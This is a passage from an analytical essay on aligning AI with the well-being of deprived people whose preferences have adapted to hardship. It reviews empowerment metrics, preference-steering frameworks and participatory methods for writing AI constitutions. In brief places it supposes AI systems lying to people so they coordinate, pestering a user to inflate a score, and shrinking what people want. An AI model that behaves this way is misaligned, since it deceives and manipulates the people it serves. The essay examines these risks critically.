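Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot might also mislead people about one another when the truth would lead them to coordinate badly. In Senegal, for example, it might have falsely told each family that the others had already stopped cutting their daughters, without waiting for a public declaration. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty to discourage such lies.

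### A repair that counts only decent options

A simple repair would count an option only if it keeps the person at or above the minimum in every area of life, she recognises it as something she could choose, and she can really take it. These are roughly the tests for whether an agency has given someone a new option. None of these papers proposes this score, and nobody seems to have trained a system on it. If *D(s)* is the number of options that pass, the repaired score could be

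$$F(s) = \log_2(1 + D(s))$$

Adding 1 makes the score zero when no option passes, since zero has no logarithm.

| Jayamma's options | Empowerment | Repaired score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four outcomes, none of which secures every basic good | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The same four and four ruinous loans | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Four outcomes, including a decent moulding job | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, but she doesn't know that women can apply | 2 bits | 0 bits |

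The repaired score rewards the kiln owner's change of policy and ignores the moneylender. It also gives the system a reason to tell Jayamma about the job.

The score would still be dangerous to maximise. Closing the kiln to women carriers wouldn't lower it, because carrying bricks never counted, but could leave Jayamma with nothing to live on. The system would therefore need a separate rule against removing options, even bad ones. Doubling a carrier's wages also wouldn't raise the score if she remained below the minimum, although she would be much better off.

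Requiring Jayamma to recognise the option creates another risk, because the system could raise its score by pestering her until she agreed that the moulding job was open to her. That may be easier than changing the kiln owner's mind. A safer test would be whether she knows how to apply and whether the owner would hire her, regardless of whether she likes the idea.

The repair needs at least two perfectionist judgements. Somebody must decide whether, for example, a job that pays enough but ruins a woman's back by the age of fifty falls below the minimum. Somebody must also decide how bad the consequences of an option must be before she can't really take it, including whether moulding is still open to Jayamma if her neighbours would stop speaking to her for doing it.

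Even ordinary empowerment depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. Researchers make this judgement for a grid when they draw the squares, but in a real town two moulding jobs at neighbouring kilns could count as one option or two.

By default, the developer would supply all these judgements, perhaps through paid raters or another language model. A sensible procedure would consult both Jayamma, who knows more about her neighbours, and a doctor, who knows more about back problems. It would also let Jayamma challenge how her own options are classified.

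### When one person's options cost another's

An assistant that expands its user's options can also reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes to raise one person's empowerment in a space shared with a second person. Depending on the conditions, the second person had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments. The assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same.

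The same could happen in a household. A husband's AI assistant might find him more ways to spend the family's savings and leave his wife without money for a doctor, even if no one told it to harm her.

Heitzig and Potham's method for combining people's power offers some protection. With their usual settings, the robot tries to keep the sum of 2^(−W) across people low, where W is a person's power in bits. If a husband and wife each have 1 bit, the sum is ½ + ½, or 1. If the robot takes away the wife's last choice, her term alone rises to 1, so no gain for her husband can make up for it. This protection is attractive, but it covers only people whom the system includes in its calculation, and it covers any choice, even one between two ruinous loans.

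### Steering preferences directly

These methods aim to change what people can do. *Constructive Alignment* proposes also governing how their preferences change, on the grounds that AI systems will influence those preferences anyway. It models the process as

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and *b* is her beliefs, all at time *t*. The AI system's action is *a*, and *m* is how its designers set up the interaction, such as how it presents information. *P* gives the probability of each possible next state. The system tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over time, within five constraints. The last column of the table applies these constraints to a woman who thinks wives should eat last.

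| Constraint | What it asks for | What it could mean for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | The conflict she feels when she first questions the custom counts as a cost |
| Reflective endorsement | She approves of the process when she looks back at the end | A system could pass by changing her mind thoroughly enough |
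| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | If the baseline is no intervention, the limit helps to preserve the custom |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't get worse | The system may correct her about anaemia, but not about what wives deserve |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps her options open when it isn't sure what she wants | This could help her, but someone must decide which options count |

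*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or violence. Intervention may then be necessary to preserve their agency. The concession is right, but it means the framework needs a further standard in exactly the cases that concern Khader.

The framework's objective also creates a danger, because it defines well-being as partly objective flourishing and partly the satisfaction of preferences. A system that can change preferences could increase satisfaction by leading people to want less, as deprivation already does. The limits on influence would restrain this, but a slow enough change might stay within them.

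This kind of control is hard to reconcile with deliberation, because the model represents the woman mainly as something to estimate and influence. If she says that a good wife eats last, the system can use her words as evidence to update its estimate of θ. In Khader's procedure, her reasons can also change the aim.

The constraints could still be useful as limits on an assistant that deliberates. Someone discussing her marriage with a persuasive assistant has good reason to want a limit on how far it can push her and a rule against giving her false beliefs. But the developer shouldn't decide in advance what her preferences should become. The assistant could show her what it thinks she wants, so that she can correct it, and tell her about any change it is trying to encourage, so that she can reject it. If she did reject the change, the assistant would have to stop pursuing it, even if it predicted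 that she would later be grateful.

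## Who decides what an AI system counts as flourishing

An assistant can show a woman its guess about what she wants and let her correct it. But she has no say over the standard of flourishing behind its questions about her meals, because a developer chose that standard before she opened the app. Khader requires people like her to help write the standard.

A village group can do this by meeting, but a company whose model answers people in dozens of countries can hear from only a few of them. To come close to what Khader asks for, the company would have to include deprived people from societies that have adapted to different conditions, let them hear one another's reasons, and give them some power over the result, including the power to change it later. Each method that developers and researchers have tried so far does part of this.

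### Voting on a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public in 2023 to write principles for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements about an issue and add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

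Software then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement *s* a score:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and the formula multiplies the shares of each group *g* that agree. If 95 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other like a statement, it scores only 0.285, below the cut-off of about 0.723, so one group can't get a statement selected alone. The researchers reworded the selected statements as instructions, such as to choose the most respectful response, and trained a model on them. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

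The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version placed more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues admit that none of their tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

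*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is a kind of majority rule, which would also govern users who reject the principles. The scoring protects a minority if its members vote differently enough for the software to treat them as a group, but it doesn't help when nearly everybody has adapted to the same thing. If 90 percent of each group in a village agreed that wives should eat last, the statement would score 0.81 and go into the constitution.

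OpenAI tried something similar with a more international panel. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya and Mexico, each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts and explained their rankings. When a model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, its rankings agreed with the panel's about 80 percent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects the panel's views, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's rankings.

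OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, using a reasoning model to help with some of the changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure these were the changes they wanted. Participants also had to read English, which would exclude many of the women Khader writes about.

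### Asking for the value behind a judgement

Votes on statements don't reveal why people agree. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that Polis, which collects such votes, produced "values" such as that the AI should be fun. Their alternative, moral-graph elicitation, starts with a chatbot interviewing each participant. The chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider when, for example, a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion asks it for advice. If participants reply with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. It then summarises their answer on a "values card", which they can edit.

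Participants then read short stories written by GPT-4 in which someone moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. On this account, a wiser value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against something else that matters. When most participants agree that the person has become wiser, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. PageRank, the algorithm best known for ranking web pages, then ranks the values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the first judgement also counts in favour of D.

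Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and got a graph of 85 values with 100 arrows between them. Most participants finished in about 15 minutes, and 89 percent thought their own value was placed fairly. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The method gave weight to relevant experience without anyone naming experts beforehand. This is encouraging, though it concerns one value and one question in one country.

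The method suits Khader's approach because it builds on what people already care about. A mother who believes in going without for her children's sake might agree that it is wiser to stay well enough to look after them.

But a story about a resentful wife who learns patience could look just as wise to people who have all had to be patient. The definition of wisdom deliberately includes no ultimate standard, so the graph can't show whether a change is learning or resignation. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that a convincing story from GPT-4 might sway people, and that nobody yet knows by how much.

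### Changing institutions as well as models

Better values in a model won't help much if the company running it earns money from something else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for a recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors. The paper proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value.

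Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. A preference ranking can't distinguish a value from an addiction or from social pressure, and a written principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues also make Nussbaum's point against Harsanyi, that correcting people's preferences requires a view about what is good for them.

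One of their proposals is an intermediary that bargains with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pays the company according to how much the users' lives improve. A job-matching service would then earn money when women got better jobs, not when they clicked on advertisements. This would be better than current incentives, but the intermediary would measure improvement by the users' own values. If Jayamma said that what mattered to her was bearing her work patiently, the service might be paid for helping her bear it.

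Edelman and colleagues say they don't want to impose any particular vision of flourishing, and most of their constraints concern the form of a value rather than its content. One of the options they cite is London and Heidari's account of AI assistance, which defines well-being by what people are able to do and be. That option is the most useful for adapted preferences because it doesn't depend entirely on what people say they value. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and the intermediary is only a proposal.

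### A chatbot that young women in Lahore helped to design

Low-income women have had a more direct influence on smaller systems. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026, *Designing Around Stigma*) built a chatbot about menstrual health with students at a public women's college in Lahore, Pakistan. Most households in the area earned less than about $150 a month. Thirty students took part in six workshops, where they discussed menstruation, tried ChatGPT and criticised its answers. One answer recommended lying under a tree for the pain, which was of little use to women without private outdoor space.

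Their influence on the new chatbot was considerable but had clear limits, judging by how the researchers built it.

| Part of the system | What the women contributed | What others decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | They used cheap data packages that cover WhatsApp but not ordinary browsing, so the researchers chose WhatsApp | WhatsApp's existing features set the limits on privacy |
| Language | They texted in Urdu written in Latin letters, mixed with English, so the chatbot did too | The researchers wrote its instructions on tone and length |
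| Knowledge | They supplied 47 questions and myths | A gynaecologist wrote or approved every answer |
| Subject | Nothing | The researchers chose menstrual health, and the chatbot declined other questions |
| Underlying model | Nothing | The researchers chose GPT-4o |
| Monitoring | They consented to it | The researchers and a doctor read the conversations |

Thirteen women, nine of them from the same college, then used the chatbot for two weeks and sent it 403 messages. Some used it to question what their families had told them. One had never taken medicine for period pain, but took some after the chatbot said it was safe. If she had put up with the pain only because she thought painkillers were harmful, correcting that belief was enough.

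The women also asked the chatbot about pregnancy, menopause and urinary infections, which hadn't come up in the workshops. Shahnawaz and colleagues think people were probably too uncomfortable to raise these topics in a group. A panel that met only as a group might therefore leave some of its members' most important needs out of a standard of flourishing.

The doctor's control over the answers probably made the chatbot safer, but it also meant that the women's beliefs could enter the system only as things for a doctor to correct, not as a way of understanding illness that the chatbot should be able to discuss. Many people in Pakistan classify foods and medicines as "hot" or "cold" according to their supposed effect on the body. When one woman asked whether her dental medicine was "warm" and had therefore made her bleed, the chatbot interpreted "warm" as referring to temperature.

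The evaluation covers thirteen college students over two weeks, with researchers supervising throughout. Shahnawaz and colleagues acknowledge that this much supervision would be hard to sustain on a larger scale. The students are also likely to be more confident readers than most poor women in Pakistan.

### Who takes part, and with what power

Participation takes time, and organisers don't always pay for it. The women in the Lahore workshops got refreshments worth about 30 cents and no money, although the later users got about $1.70 each. This may be reasonable in a student project, though a company that sells the resulting product has less excuse. A large payment could also put pressure on poor people to take part. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that participation leaves communities to do the work of explaining their values. Well-organised groups will do this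 better, so participation could widen existing inequalities.

The panels also tend to leave out the people Khader is most concerned about. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without screening produced poor data. They recommend more teaching and more time for discussion in places where people have little experience of AI. The George Institute (2025), which developed a chatbot that reads answers aloud for community health workers in India, observes that designers often leave out people with low literacy because they assume such people can't adapt to new technology. Who takes part affects the result; Li cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules that differed from developers' rules.

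The most serious complaint is about power. *Lost in Translation* (2025) assesses three countries' consultations on AI using a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it make the final decision. OpenAI's panel would fall between the two, because it gave feedback. The votes in Collective Constitutional AI had a more direct effect, but the moderators removed a suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution alone couldn't make the AI do so. Participants could therefore influence only what the training method could change.

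None of these projects let participants decide whether to build the system. A company can fairly say that 1,000 strangers have no right to cancel its product. But a health ministry that wants to replace nurses' visits with a chatbot owes the patients that choice, because they can't easily get care elsewhere.

### When the participants have adapted

Even a representative, well-paid panel with real power might set too low a standard for flourishing if its members have resigned themselves to hardship. In *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (roughly, "I have no questions"), Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2025) offered a chatbot about pregnancy to 48 women in Lahore. Nine used it, and only five used it more than once. Some women said they had no questions and then described dizziness, anaemia or persistent pain. A 34-year-old teacher was in hospital in her ninth month with diabetes and trouble breathing. She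 hadn't sought help earlier because she believed this was "just what a mother has to endure".

If a developer had asked these women what they needed from a chatbot, many would have said nothing. They might have adapted to their circumstances, been afraid to answer, or had no phone available. Almost three in ten shared a phone or had no smartphone, and one woman asked whether the chatbot's answers would cause trouble in her household. The developer couldn't have known the reason from their silence alone.

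Suppose the teacher had joined a panel before she fell ill. The panel has to decide whether a chatbot should suggest a doctor when a pregnant woman mentions in passing that she can't catch her breath. The teacher votes no, because she thinks all mothers go through it.

The panel could give a doctor's vote more weight than hers. It makes sense to trust the doctor about what breathlessness may indicate, but not about how much a woman should have to put up with. Doctors also know less about what women can do with their advice than about the medical risks. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) compared the answers of Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for reproductive health, with the criteria in an expert-written test. It found mismatches over culture in a question about breastfeeding in public, and over how people pay for care in a question about the price of fertility treatment. Klingefjord and colleagues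 object that choosing experts in advance also prevents a panel from recognising new expertise.

Another answer is to give the panel more information and more time. The teacher could hear the medical facts and meet women who had asked for help and got it. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that works on maternal health, found in 2025 that curiosity mattered more than income or education in how pregnant women and new mothers took to technology. Exposure to other places through work or migration helped shape that curiosity, which gives developers a reason to include women who have moved away and come back. Letting people answer in private first would also help, since the students in Lahore asked some questions only when they were alone with the chatbot.

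But this kind of deliberation is slow, as it was in the Senegalese classes. If the panel still thinks mothers should endure breathlessness, the developer, like the aid worker, has to decide when to accept a refusal.

The remaining answer starts from a minimum standard that the participants can revise. A first draft might include enough food, treatment for dangerous illness and freedom from violence, and nothing else. The panel would fill in the details and could add to the list. The teacher's belief that mothers must endure would then affect how the chatbot brought up seeing a doctor, but would not by itself remove health from the standard.

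Unless people outside the company can change the "revisable" list, it is still the developer's list, even if the developer consults them. Begon's test suggests that anyone could propose adding a good, but a proposal to remove one would carry weight only if it came from people who had had a real chance to enjoy it. The company should face the same restriction, and should publish its reasons whenever it rejects a change. No developer seems to have tried this.

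The rule will annoy somebody who has never had a particular good and sincerely doesn't want it, because she can't vote to remove it from the list. This would be unacceptable if the assistant used the list to overrule her, but it should use the list only to ask questions and make suggestions, which she can decline. This limit also reduces the damage if the first draft of the list is wrong.

A revisable minimum is the best of these answers, but it needs the other two, because experts have to supply the facts and, without deliberation, whoever wrote the first draft would decide the details. A revisable minimum also suits a model that serves many societies, because the short list can stay the same while local panels specify what it requires. A panel in rural Punjab might decide that a woman can reach a doctor only if a relative is free to go with her, while a panel in Manchester might care more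 about the waiting list. If a woman had just moved from one place to the other, the assistant would have to ask her which problem she has.
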